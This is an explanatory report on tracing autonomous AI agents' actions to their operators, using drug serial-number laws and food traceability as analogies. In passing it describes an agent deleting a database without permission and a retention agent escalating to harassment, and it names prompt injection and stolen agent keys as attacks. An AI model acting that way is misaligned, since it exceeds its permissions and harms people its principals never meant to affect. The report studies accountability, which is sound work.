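# Keeping the actions of autonomous AI agents attributable across the internet

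## What does it mean to attribute an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is a software system that acts through websites, programming interfaces and other tools with limited human supervision. People and companies use agents to buy goods, book travel, write and run code, answer customers and probe computer systems for weaknesses. Attribution means linking an observed action to the agent that took it, to the party that deployed that agent, and to a legal person, meaning a human or organisation that a court can hold to its obligations. This is often difficult because an agent's request may pass through other agents, resellers, payment services and platforms before it takes effect, and each of them keeps separate records or none at all.

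Other industries faced a version of this problem long before software did. Drug makers put serial numbers on packages, food companies keep records of lots, and police forces record everyone who handles a piece of evidence. Engineers now propose similar tools for AI agents: identifiers, tokens that carry delegated authority, signed logs and labels of origin. To judge any of these tools, people need some agreement on who the parties are and which things must be linked to each other.

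### The parties

Definitions of an agent differ in how much independence they require. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent as any system that can make decisions and act with limited human supervision in pursuit of complex goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, is stricter and requires a product to do most of its work alone, make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, change something outside the conversation, and handle vague requests. Actions that change something outside the conversation need attribution because they can affect people who never chose to use the software.

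The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The *operator* deploys the agent and holds the account it runs under. The *model vendor* hosts the language model that the agent calls, and logs each call against an account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this log holds each call's input, output, time, session and account. An *intermediary* is any party or system, including another agent, that an action passes through between the agent and whoever the action affects.

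One party can fill several of these roles. A programmer who runs an agent on her own account is both principal and operator. A traveller who uses the assistant in a travel app is only a principal. The app's owner is the operator, and the model vendor may know who the owner is without knowing who the traveller is.

### A cheap flight that was not

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) give an example in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and asks for a refund, but cannot establish which of the three agents was at fault.

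Suppose an assistant company operates the user's agent and pays a vendor for the model behind it. Each party would then know roughly the following.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request for a cheap fare and the ticket that came back | What the three agents sent one another |
| Assistant company (operator) | The request, its own agent's steps, the agency's replies | What the agency's agent ordered from the airline |
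| Model vendor | Text entering and leaving the model, the time, the operator's account | Whether anyone issued a ticket, and on what terms |
| Booking agency | The order it received and the order it placed | The user's original words, and the vendor account behind the calling agent |
| Airline | The agency's order, the payment, the passenger's name | Everything that happened before the agency's order |

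The airline has the name of one legal person, the passenger, because a ticket requires it. That name doesn't help identify the agent that changed a cheap fare to business class. If the agency's agent ordered business class, the airline sold what that agent ordered, and its records will be accurate and complete but still won't answer the user's question.

### Three links

*Visibility into AI Agents* uses "visibility" for information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. Attribution is narrower and starts from a single action. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) describe a Chinese national identity system that they helped build. They divide attribution into a link from action to agent and a link from agent to principal. Splitting the second link at the operator's account is useful because the company that holds the account and the body that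 can vouch for its owner are often different. This gives three links: from the action to a particular running instance of an agent, from the instance to the operator's account, and from the account to a legal person.

An action cannot be linked to a particular agent instance if nobody can tell that an agent acted. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, describes people giving their own passwords to agents. The service may then be unable to distinguish the agent from the human, and its log shows the customer logging in. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the products they surveyed do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. Even honest disclosure may not be enough, because a product's name does not identify which of the thousands of copies running at that moment acted.

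An airline could be certain that a single instance had made forty bookings but not know whose account it ran under, because the link from instance to account is missing. The link can also lead to the wrong account. Many agents identify themselves to services with an API key, a long fixed password for software. NIST points out that such a key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it.

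The link from account to legal person fails when someone opens an account with a stolen card or pays a stranger to open it. A trace can then end at a specific legal person who is not the responsible one, as He and colleagues concede of their own design. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, gives the analogy that police may know John Doe's car killed a pedestrian without knowing that John Doe was driving.

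How many of the links someone needs to trace depends on their purpose. In *Untangling Attribution*, Clark and Landau discuss an attack that floods a website with traffic from many hijacked computers. To stop it, the defender needs the addresses of the attacking machines immediately, though not all of them. To prosecute, the authorities need to identify a person, but they can wait. Similarly, an airline that wants to halt a burst of bookings only needs to recognise the agent instance making them, while the user who wants the fare back needs to know which company to contact.

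### Hashes and signatures

Proposals for strengthening these links often use two mathematical tools. The first is the hash, a short fingerprint of some data. A toy version numbers the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, adds up the numbers for a word, divides the total by 33 and keeps the remainder. ECONOMY adds up to 90, which leaves 24, and BUSINESS adds up to 108, which leaves 9. If ECONOMY is changed to BUSINESS after the order is sent, anyone who recorded the 24 at the time can tell that the word has changed.

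The toy is easy to cheat because rearranging the letters gives the same result. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. A company can therefore give an outsider the hash of a record and keep the record private until a dispute arises. It can also include each record's hash in the next record, so that if a record is later changed, it no longer matches the hash stored in the one after it.

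A digital signature adds a secret. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a public key that matches it. In a miniature of RSA, a widely used scheme, let the secret key be 7 and the public key the pair of numbers 3 and 33. To sign ECONOMY, the user's agent takes the hash, 24, and computes

24⁷ mod 33 = 18,

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. It sends the order with the 18 attached. The booking agency uses the public key to compute

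18³ mod 33 = 24,

which is the hash of ECONOMY, so the signature checks. If someone on the way had changed the order to BUSINESS, the agency would have worked out a hash of 9 and seen that it did not match. With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret key by trial. In practice a number of more than 600 digits takes the place of 33, and a forger would have to split it into its prime factors.

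A valid signature shows the agency only that someone with the secret key signed exactly this order. The agency does not learn who that was, whether a thief has copied the key, or whether the order matches what the user wanted. If the user's agent had misread the request and signed BUSINESS, the signature would still have been valid. A signature supports attribution only if someone trustworthy has recorded whose key it is and the owner has kept the key safe.

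### Cause, authority and liability

Clark and Landau note that attributing an action generally means assigning it a cause, whereas in network security it means identifying who is responsible. With agents, it is easy to establish one without the other. Suppose the records prove that the booking agency's agent ordered business class. The agent may have misunderstood the request, followed the agency's instruction to favour expensive fares, or read a sentence that someone had planted on a web page to redirect agents (prompt injection). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) considers a harmful action that comes after 30 reasoning steps and 12 tool calls. To explain why the agent took any one step, an analyst would need a causal account of the entire run up to that point, and the survey finds that existing methods cannot supply one. *AUDITA* (2026)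 proposes a method for finding causes after the event. It uses identifiers, logs and delegation certificates as raw material and treats causal analysis as a further task that these records do not accomplish by themselves.

Authority concerns whether the agent was allowed to act. If the user had given the agent permission to spend up to $3,000 on flights, the business-class ticket might be authorised even though the user had asked for something cheap. Conversely, a company can know exactly which of its agents deleted a database, even though that agent had no permission to touch it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who bears legal responsibility for it or whether the grant of authority was valid. They are promoting their own legal registry, but the distinction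 does not depend on it. Booth and colleagues, who have no such product, listed how to bind agents' actions back to human authorisation among their open questions.

Liability, the question of who must pay, can remain in dispute even when attribution is obvious. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case that Blycha and colleagues discuss, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misrepresentations by the chatbot on its website. It was clear whose chatbot it was, but the airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a "remarkable" submission and rejected it.

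Liability still depends on attribution, because a claimant has nobody to sue if the agent is anonymous, even if they can describe its conduct in full detail. The law determines what else the claimant must prove. Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether those who deploy agents should face strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault. Under such a rule, the user with the wrong ticket would need to show which company's agent caused the damage but not why it behaved as it did, so the claim would depend more on attribution.

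### Evidence in two places

When an agent runs on a vendor's model, the evidence is split between the vendor and the service the agent affects. The service sees the agent's actions, its network traffic and any account it used there. According to Chocron and colleagues, none of this identifies the model vendor, the session or the vendor account behind the agent. The vendor has the account and the session but sees only what crosses its own interface, not the agent's tools or what they did to anyone else's systems.

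In one of their examples, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's servers. The second company has a record of the requests. The model's vendor has a session in which a customer's software kept asking a model about prices, which looks like ordinary business. A complaint that "some agent hit our site at 10:04" does little to help the vendor find that session among all those running at that minute. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was traced to OpenAI's agents only when Hugging Face's inquiry was connected with a separate one at OpenAI. If an operator runs the model on its own hardware, there is no vendor log, and the other half of the evidence is held by the operator, who may have the most reason to hide it.

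### What agents add to an old difficulty

Investigators face much the same problem with human attackers. Lin imagines an intrusion into a US Defense Department computer. The traffic comes from a machine in Arkansas whose owner has no part in the attack. George controls that machine from Greece. He is a Chinese citizen in a Russian crime group whose leader is a friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Investigators could attribute the intrusion to a machine, to George, or to whoever is ultimately responsible, and each attribution needs different evidence. Clark and Landau conclude that reliably tracing every action on the internet to a person would still not deter attacks that pass through a series of hijacked computers. Identifiers for agents have a similar limitation, because if an attacker takes over someone else's agent, even an accurate identifier will lead to that agent's owner rather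 than to the attacker.

Agents can work far faster than people, one operator can run many at once, and a single task may spawn several more. Blycha and colleagues point out that the legally responsible person may not know that some of these additional tasks exist. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that the further a human is from an attack, the fewer clues tie that human to it, and that if both Russians and Chinese use the same AI, a script it wrote is poor evidence of which of them attacked. Other clues, such as motive and the ownership of the machines involved, would remain even after a fully automated attack.

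The larger change may be harm that nobody intended. Lin notes that attribution, which traditionally begins once investigators suspect foul play, does not usually involve accidents. Chocron and colleagues describe a customer-retention agent that is told to reduce cancellations, finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment. Its operator is not trying to hide and would probably switch it off if told about the problem, but the person receiving the messages does not know whom to tell. Investigators can resolve one such case by combining platform records, payment trails and legal orders. But each case requires its own inquiry across several organisations, and Chocron and colleagues expect agents to generate incidents faster than investigators can resolve them this way.

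## What have laws requiring serial numbers on medicines achieved?

Prescription medicines pass through several companies before they reach a patient, and a patient who finds the wrong tablets in a bottle usually knows only which pharmacy supplied it. Laws in the United States and the European Union require a serial number on every package, so that investigators can start from existing records instead of opening a new inquiry for every bad bottle. In the US, each company must record whom it bought a package from and whom it sold it to. The EU requires few records of a package's movements and has pharmacies check the number at the end of the supply chain.

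### Following a package in the United States

The US law is the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 (DSCSA), codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*. It covers manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and dispensers, which are mostly pharmacies. The manufacturer prints a product identifier on each package, in a square barcode. The identifier combines a drug code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date. Packages from the same production batch share a lot number, but each should have its own serial number. Manufacturers had to start printing identifiers in November 2017, and since November 2020 pharmacies may not trade in new stock without them.

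Whenever a package changes owner, the seller must give the buyer *transaction information*: the product, its strength, the quantity, the lot number, the date, and the names and addresses of both companies. The seller must also provide a *transaction statement*, declaring that it is authorised to trade, bought from an authorised company, and did not knowingly ship suspect goods or supply false information. Companies must keep these records for at least six years. Until November 2023, the seller also had to provide a *transaction history*, often called a pedigree, which listed every earlier sale back to the manufacturer. A pharmacy that dispenses a bottle to a patient does not have to pass on any of these records, and nobody has to mark the serial number as used.

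Since 2015, companies may trade only with authorised partners. Wholesalers must hold a valid state licence to qualify until federal licensing rules take effect. The law therefore links each buyer's and seller's account to a legal person before any package moves, and that person has a name, an address and a licence that can be revoked.

A pharmacy that suspects something is wrong with a medicine must set the stock aside and investigate. It has to check the identifiers on at least three packages or 10% of the suspect stock, whichever is more, and the manufacturer normally has 24 hours to answer the pharmacy's request. But the U.S. Code defines "verification" narrowly, as determining whether the identifier on the package corresponds to one that the manufacturer or repackager assigned. A match does not show where the bottle has been, or whether another bottle carries the same number.

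### Postponed deadlines

The law set 27 November 2023 as the date from which companies would have to exchange data in a compatible electronic format, list the serial number of every package in a shipment, and help regulators reconstruct all the sales back to the manufacturer. The duty to pass on a transaction history ended the same day, so an investigator would ask each company for its own record instead of relying on a document that travelled with the goods.

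The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the law, announced in August 2023 that it would give companies another year to comply. In a letter, *DSCSA Exemptions from Section 582(g)(1)* (2024), it then granted further exemptions to companies that had at least begun to connect their systems. Manufacturers and repackagers had until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025 and larger pharmacies until November 2025.

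Many companies had already built the connections, but the data sent through them was sometimes incomplete or wrong. Companies told the FDA that they could not fix these errors without significantly delaying shipments, including those of drugs in short supply. If 48 bottles arrive at a wholesaler with data for only 47, the wholesaler must either hold back a bottle that is almost certainly genuine or accept it without the required record. The letter gives no error rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from bad data and how much from companies preparing late.

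A separate exemption for small pharmacies was due to end on 27 November 2026, but on 6 August 2026 the FDA extended it by a year, according to *A Refill on Relief* by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* counts a pharmacy as small if the company that owns it has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. The agency said it needed the time to finish a study of whether such pharmacies can afford and operate the necessary equipment. The 2013 law required that study by May 2022. The FDA opened its survey only in August 2026, and more than 500 pharmacies and other small dispensers responded, according to *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026), a notice from the pharmacists' association NCPA.

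Small pharmacies must still buy only from authorised partners, keep sale records and investigate suspect products. The FDA enforces these older duties. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to Pure Indulgence Aesthetics. ArentFox Schiff report that the business had handled products without identifiers and could not show that it had dealt only with authorised partners.

### Forged histories for HIV medicines

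In August 2020 a pharmacy in Brawley, California, told the drug maker Gilead that a customer had found Tylenol in a bottle of Biktarvy, an HIV medicine. BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold* identifies the seller as Safe Chain Solutions, a wholesaler in Maryland. The pharmacy knew who had sold it the bottle, but tracing it further back was harder because Safe Chain repeatedly refused to name its supplier or provide the pedigree (the record of earlier sales), according to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication.

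By January 2022 Gilead had identified 85,247 fake or tampered bottles. CTV News' *Gilead says counterfeit versions of its HIV drugs ended up with patients* reported that unauthorised distributors had sold pharmacies more than $250 million of these medicines over two years. According to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies—and patients* (2022), a network bought bottles from patients, removed identifying information, refilled and resealed them, and sold them through distributors with forged histories. Some bottles contained the wrong HIV medicine, and others contained pebbles.

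The bottles were often authentic. If one still had the manufacturer's identifier on it, a check against Gilead's list would have found a match, because Gilead had made that bottle, but the check could not have shown that a patient had already emptied it.

Some of the forged histories could have been detected without serial numbers. Gilead (2021) argued in a court filing that any history beginning with a sale to a company outside its list of authorised distributors had to be false, so anyone who knew the list could have rejected such a document from its first entry. But the papers for bottles at a pharmacy in Tyler, Texas, led back to AmerisourceBergen, which was an authorised distributor, and Gilead said that these papers were fake too. Exposing a forgery like this requires asking the named distributor whether it ever sold the bottles, because a forger cannot change the distributor's own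 records. The electronic rules of 2023 should make this check faster, but they took effect after the fraud, so the case does not test them.

Safe Chain's owners, Patrick and Charles Boyd, bought and resold more than 28,000 bottles between April 2020 and September 2021, according to the Justice Department's *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*. They paid suppliers more than $92.8 million. Pharmacies complained about wrong drugs as early as August 2020, and the company's director of compliance repeatedly raised concerns. The brothers kept buying from the same suppliers. One patient swallowed an antipsychotic from a bottle labelled as HIV medicine and was unconscious for 24 hours. A jury convicted the brothers in October 2025, and in March 2026 a court sentenced them to 18 and 20 years in prison.

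In the flight example, the booking agency's agent is in the same position as Safe Chain was. The user can identify the company they dealt with, but can learn about earlier steps only if that company keeps honest records and shares them, or if someone further along the chain can contradict its account.

### Deactivating numbers in Europe

The EU adopted its Falsified Medicines Directive in 2011, and the detailed rules, Delegated Regulation 2016/161, have applied since February 2019. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) explains how the system works. The manufacturer seals each pack with an anti-tampering device, prints a unique code on it and uploads the code to a central hub connected to national databases. When a pharmacy dispenses the pack, it scans the code. If the code is active, the pharmacy deactivates it, and every later check fails.

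Wholesalers do not have to scan packs that come from the manufacturer or its designated wholesaler, though they must check higher-risk packs. The databases therefore do not show where a pack is between the factory and the pharmacy. Regulators are supposed to have a full audit trail across borders, but the European Commission found that it was not immediately available to them. The system is better at stopping a bad pack at the counter than at showing who introduced it. It could have stopped one of the refilled bottles of HIV medicine if the first pharmacy had deactivated the code.

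At the start, false alarms nearly made the checks useless. In July 2019 about 3% of scans produced a false alert (Brennan, 2019, *40% of Manufacturers Fail to Connect to EU Medicines Verification System*), because manufacturers had uploaded codes wrongly or not at all, and pharmacies had misconfigured scanners or outdated software. The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO), the industry body that runs the system, advised pharmacies to keep dispensing packs that triggered false alerts until the overall rate fell below 0.05%, because it feared that up to 2,000 products would otherwise run short.

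The rate has since fallen a long way. In early 2024, seven countries still had rates between 0.16% and 1.17%, and six allowed pharmacists to dispense packs despite an alert. By December 2025 the overall rate was 0.08%, according to Queirós's EMVO presentation, *EMVO and EMVS Update*. Finland's rate was lower in 2025, at about one alert per 10,000 checks, according to its national verification body, FiMVO (2026).

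Queirós puts the system's traffic at about 14 billion transactions a year, so an alert rate of 0.08% would mean about 11 million alerts a year, or fewer if some transactions are not checks. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had recorded only 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines between 2019 and the Commission's report in 2024. That count covers only medicines authorised for the whole EU, and some fakes surely went unnoticed, but the gap is so wide that a pharmacist who sees an alert can reasonably expect a technical fault.

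Some pharmacists told the Commission's researchers that they had stopped deactivating packs because the alerts caused delays and annoyed patients. In September 2023, pharmacies and other dispensers failed to deactivate 26% of the packs they should have, but this fell to about 10% by December 2025. Each skipped scan leaves the pack's number active, so a counterfeiter can reuse it.

It is still unclear whether the EU law has reduced the number of fakes. The European Commission concluded that it could not make a firm assessment, partly because countries count cases differently and partly because the system was incomplete. Every national regulator that answered its survey thought the legal supply chain was already safe before the law. Most of the fakes authorities detected were outside that chain, often on unauthorised websites, where nobody scans the packs.

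### Copied numbers on Ozempic pens

In October 2023 the EMA warned of fake pens of Ozempic, a diabetes medicine, at wholesalers in the EU and the UK. The pens had German labels and came from wholesalers in Austria and Germany. Their batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers came from genuine packs, so they would have matched the manufacturer's list. When someone scanned them, the EU database showed the serial numbers as inactive, which exposed the fakes.

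The MHRA (2023), Britain's medicines regulator, found fake Ozempic pens at two UK wholesalers and accounted for all of them. Neither agency found evidence that a patient had received one from a legal pharmacy. That was fortunate, because EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* (2023) reports that a German laboratory found a type of insulin in suspect pens instead of Ozempic's active ingredient. The scan detected the fakes only after they had passed through several companies and crossed borders. German and Austrian regulators cited the wholesalers in their countries for not following required procedures, including security measures.

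Fakes also reached the US. In December 2023 the FDA seized thousands of units and told pharmacies to look for one lot number and one serial number (FDA, 2025). It did not say whether the serial number came from a genuine pack. In April 2025 it seized several hundred more, which combined an authentic lot number with an illegitimate serial number, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *FDA Alert*. A check against the manufacturer's list could therefore have caught them. For a smaller group of fakes in December 2025, the FDA told pharmacies to check the position of the expiry date on the label.

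To see what deactivation adds, suppose a counterfeiter copies the serial number of one undispensed pack onto 100 fakes. All 101 packs go to pharmacies that scan every pack and refuse to dispense any that triggers an alarm.

| Which pack reaches a scanner first | Alarms with deactivation | Fakes dispensed with deactivation | Alarms without deactivation | Fakes dispensed without deactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
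| The genuine pack | 100, all on fakes | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A fake | 100, on 99 fakes and the genuine pack | 1 | 0 | 100 |

Without deactivation, every scan passes because the number is on the manufacturer's list, whereas deactivating the number at the first scan makes all later scans fail. If the packs arrive in random order, the first is a fake 100 times out of 101. The genuine pack then raises an alarm, because the database shows that someone has already used the number but not which pack is real. If the counterfeiter copies a number that a pharmacy has already deactivated, as with the Ozempic pens, all 100 fakes raise an alarm.

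The result depends on pharmacies scanning the packs. If they skip 10% of packs, about 10 of the 100 fakes reach patients unchecked, and at the 2023 rate of 26%, about 26 do. A counterfeiter could also copy 100 different numbers, one for each fake. Whichever pack was scanned first, the fake or its original, would then pass, and the other would raise an alarm. If the order were random, about 50 fakes would pass and 50 genuine packs would raise alarms. Deactivation still makes fraud more expensive, because each number can get only one pack past the scanners.

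### What carries over to agents

A thief can copy an agent's key, just as a counterfeiter can copy the serial number on an injection pen. An airline that only compares keys with a list of valid ones will accept the thief's bookings. The airline cannot deactivate the key after one booking, because the real agent needs it for the next. It can require a fresh number in each signed request and reject any number it has seen before, which engineers call replay protection. This stops someone who has copied a request, but someone who has copied the secret key can still sign new requests with new numbers.

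Much of the protection in medicine comes from limiting who may take part. Gilead could recognise some forged histories because it sold to a short list of distributors, and regulators could act against the Austrian and German wholesalers because they knew the companies' identities. A website could likewise accept only agents whose operators had registered with a trusted body. But it would turn away some honest customers, and harmful agents could move to sites with looser rules, much as sellers of fake medicines use unauthorised websites. Members of a closed system can also lie, as the Boyd brothers did.

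The postponed deadlines suggest that shared records will be harder to achieve than shared identifiers. American companies put serial numbers on packages years before they could reliably exchange matching data about them. A flight booking that passes through three agents would need three companies to record the same request in compatible ways. If the airline refused every booking with an incomplete record, most of the people it turned away would probably be honest, and the airline would face the same pressure as the FDA to make exceptions. EMVO's experience suggests lowering the false-alarm rate before asking anyone to act on alarms.

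Unlike an agent, a package can be in only one place at a time. If pharmacies in Lisbon and Helsinki scan the same serial number within an hour, at least one of the packs is a copy. But an operator may legitimately run thousands of instances of one agent at once, so finding the same agent identifier in two places doesn't prove that one is fake unless each instance has its own identifier.

Copying is also much cheaper online. To sell 100 fake pens, a counterfeiter has to obtain pens, print cartons and find a wholesaler willing to buy them. Copying a web request costs nothing, and 100 copies can reach 100 websites before a shared database has registered the first. If the signature on each request covers the name of the intended website, the other 99 can refuse it without consulting a database. Fake medicines also tend to have physical flaws, whereas a copied request is identical to the original.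 In 2025 Gilead's investigators examined a bottle from a New York pharmacy that had a misspelled label and was eight tablets short.

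## Why do food investigations lose the trail?

A bottle of tablets keeps one serial number from the factory until a patient opens it, but food is usually mixed or divided along the way. Mills blend wheat from many farms, warehouses open cases and send out single items, and kitchens chop tomatoes, peppers and coriander into the same salsa. Anyone tracing an illness back to a farm can lose the trail at any of these steps, even when every company has kept the records the law requires.

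### One step back, one step forward

The US Bioterrorism Act of 2002 told the FDA to make food companies keep records for use in an emergency. Under the resulting rules, a company must record who supplied, received and transported each food, with dates, quantities and contact details. It must produce these records within 24 hours if the FDA asks. People in the industry call this system "one step back, one step forward", because no company has to know about anyone beyond its immediate suppliers and customers. An investigator is supposed to follow the records from company to company back to a farm.

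Suppose a warehouse buys 100 cases of lettuce from one farm on Monday and 100 from another on Tuesday, then sends 20 cases to a restaurant on Wednesday. Its records can describe all three deliveries correctly without showing which farm's lettuce the restaurant got. The warehouse could connect the deliveries by recording lot numbers, but under the rules, only manufacturers, processors and packers have to do that, and only if a lot number exists.

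For *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009), the US health department's Office of Inspector General tried to trace 40 products bought in four metropolitan areas, including eggs, flour, yogurt and bagged salad. Staff asked each company in turn where the product had come from. They traced five products through every stage, and three of those were cartons of eggs that had gone directly from a farm to a shop. For 31 others, they could identify only the companies that had probably handled the product. For the last four (a tomato, a bag of ice, a bottle of juice and a bottle of water), at least one company gave no information about possible sources.

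Much of the missing information was not legally required. Of the 38 processors, packers and manufacturers that the inspectors interviewed, only two broke the rule on keeping lot numbers. But 30 of the 44 distributors, wholesalers and storage companies kept no lot numbers, nor did any of the 21 retailers, and the law did not require them to. The company that stored the wheat for one bag of flour could not tell which farms had supplied that wheat, so it listed every farm that had delivered wheat during the previous harvest season.

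Many companies also broke the rules. Of the 118 that had to keep records, 70 (59%) could not supply all the required contact details. Companies more often lacked details of customers (52% of companies) and transporters (46%) than of suppliers (20%), whose details matter most for tracing food backwards. A quarter of the managers who answered had never heard of the requirements.

The inspectors acknowledged that their results do not represent the whole food supply. The results may even make it look better than it is, because three shops ignored the request and the team replaced their products with ones from other shops.

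### Tomatoes first, then peppers

In the spring of 2008, people across the United States fell ill with a type of salmonella called Saintpaul. Investigators in New Mexico and Texas compared what people who fell ill in May had eaten with what healthy people had eaten, and found a strong link to raw tomatoes, according to *Multistate Outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul Infections Linked to Raw Produce*, an account by the CDC, the US public health agency. On 7 June the authorities warned the public about tomatoes. New cases kept appearing, though at a lower rate.

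By July there were 971 known cases in 40 states. Several groups of people had fallen ill after eating at the same restaurants, which led the CDC to consider foods that people often eat with tomatoes, according to its update reposted in barfblog's *Salmonella Saintpaul sickens 971 in 40 states; 4 in Canada* (2008). On 21 July, more than six weeks after the tomato warning, the FDA announced that it had found the outbreak strain on a jalapeño pepper. The CDC concluded that jalapeño and serrano peppers grown, harvested or packed in Mexico were major sources of the outbreak. A study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *2008 outbreak of Salmonella Saintpaul infections associated with raw produce*, counted 1,500 cases. About a fifth of the patients went to hospital, and two died.

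Some delay was unavoidable, because health departments needed two to three weeks on average to link a new illness to the outbreak. But the early focus on tomatoes came largely from what people remembered eating. Tomatoes, jalapeños and coriander often end up in the same dish, and a diner may notice the tomato in a salsa but not the minced pepper.

This could mislead an investigator. Suppose that jalapeños in salsa are the only contaminated food, and that 80 of 100 ill people ate the salsa, compared with 20 of 100 healthy people. Everyone who ate it remembers the tomatoes, but only half know that it contained jalapeños. Investigators compare the groups with an *odds ratio*. For each group, they divide the number of people who report a food by the number who do not, then divide the ill group's result by the healthy group's.

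| Food | Ill people who report it | Healthy people who report it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | (80/20) ÷ (20/80) = 16 |
| Jalapeños | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 | (40/60) ÷ (10/90) = 6 |

The harmless tomatoes look more strongly linked to illness than the contaminated peppers. The real studies found an odds ratio of 5.6 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 30.3) for eating raw tomatoes and 2.9 for having a raw jalapeño in the household.

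Better company records might have shown sooner that investigators were wrong to suspect tomatoes. They traced tomatoes back from many patients and did not arrive at a single source. Tomatoes might not have been the cause, but the records could also have been poor, because packers and distributors often sort and repack tomatoes from several farms. The restaurant clusters were more informative because diners at one restaurant ate from the same deliveries, and investigators could learn the ingredients from the kitchen instead of relying on anyone's memory.

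Many people stopped buying tomatoes altogether in June and July. The Produce Safety Project's *Breakdown*, a review of the response, argues that inconsistent official announcements may have contributed to this.

### A code that warehouses may not change

The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 ordered the FDA to require better records for high-risk foods. The FDA missed its January 2013 deadline for proposing the requirements, and the advocacy group Center for Food Safety sued. A court ordered the agency to publish a proposal by September 2020, according to Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Delays FSMA 204 Traceability Rule Compliance Date by 30 Months*. The final rule followed in November 2022.

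The rule defines *critical tracking events*, such as packing, shipping, receiving and transforming a food. At each event, a company must record *key data elements*, such as the place, date, quantity and, most importantly, the *traceability lot code*. The company that first packs a crop assigns this code. For fish from a boat, the first company to receive the catch on land assigns it. Every later company must record the same code and information about who assigned it. Companies must provide the records within 24 hours, according to NC State Extension's *FDA FSMA 204 Food Traceability Rule*.

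A company must assign a new lot code to a food it transforms, but must not do so if it only ships or stores the food. The International Fresh Produce Association's *Getting Started with the Food Traceability Rule* explains that transformation includes mixing, repacking and relabelling. The record of a transformation lists the new code, each incoming lot code and the quantity used from each lot, according to Azzule's *Transformation Requirements for FSMA 204* (2024), a software vendor's summary.

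An investigator tracing the warehouse lettuce could then read the code in the restaurant's records and go directly to the packer. According to Food Safety Magazine, a main purpose of the code is to skip low-risk storage and handling stages.

No company has to follow the rule yet. The original deadline was 20 January 2026, but in August 2025 the FDA proposed delaying it until 20 July 2028. Even the few well-prepared companies had worried about meeting the first deadline, partly because they depended on accurate data from less prepared partners, according to *Identifying Additional Flexibilities*, a paper that the FDA published for discussion in 2026. Congress later directed the FDA not to enforce the rule before July 2028 and to look for ways to relax its lot-tracking requirement.

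The requirement may therefore be weaker by the time it takes effect. Beach (2026) reports in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* that in October 2026 the FDA was planning to exempt certain restaurants and other small food businesses with annual revenue between $250,000 and $1 million. The agency is taking written comments on lot tracking until 6 December. Congress's temporary funding law expires on 11 December, and its replacement may or may not repeat the instruction to relax the rule. Marler (2026) argues in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* that the lot code is the only part of the rule that makes tracing faster.

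Marler is a lawyer who represents many people who fell ill in a 2026 outbreak of the parasite Cyclospora, which the FDA linked to iceberg lettuce from central Mexico. In September, QSR Web's *Cyclospora outbreak nears end* (2026) reported at least 11,458 illnesses and two deaths. In November, Marler put the number of people sickened above 20,000. He says the traceback took weeks, largely because companies between the packer and the restaurants probably had not recorded matching lot codes. His explanation fits the 2009 findings, but it is tentative because the FDA has not finished its investigation, and he has an interest in the outcome.

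### Mixing five lots at a time

A lot code can survive any number of warehouses, but mixing makes tracing harder even with perfect records. Suppose a mill blends five lots of wheat into one lot of flour, a second company blends five lots of flour into a cake mix, and a bakery blends five lots of cake mix into a batch of cakes. One cake can then contain wheat from

5 × 5 × 5 = 125

source lots, or fewer if some of the blends share ingredients.

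If each company records which five lots went into each blend, an investigator can list all 125. Without those records, the investigator has to consider every lot each company might have used. The table assumes that each company had 20 lots in stock when it made its blend and that no two blends shared a lot.

| Blending stages | Possible source lots if every company lists its inputs | Possible source lots if no company does |
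|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 25 | 400 |
| 3 | 125 | 8,000 |

If only the company making the cake mix fails to list its inputs, there are 5 × 20 × 5 = 500 candidates, four times as many as when all three companies have complete records.

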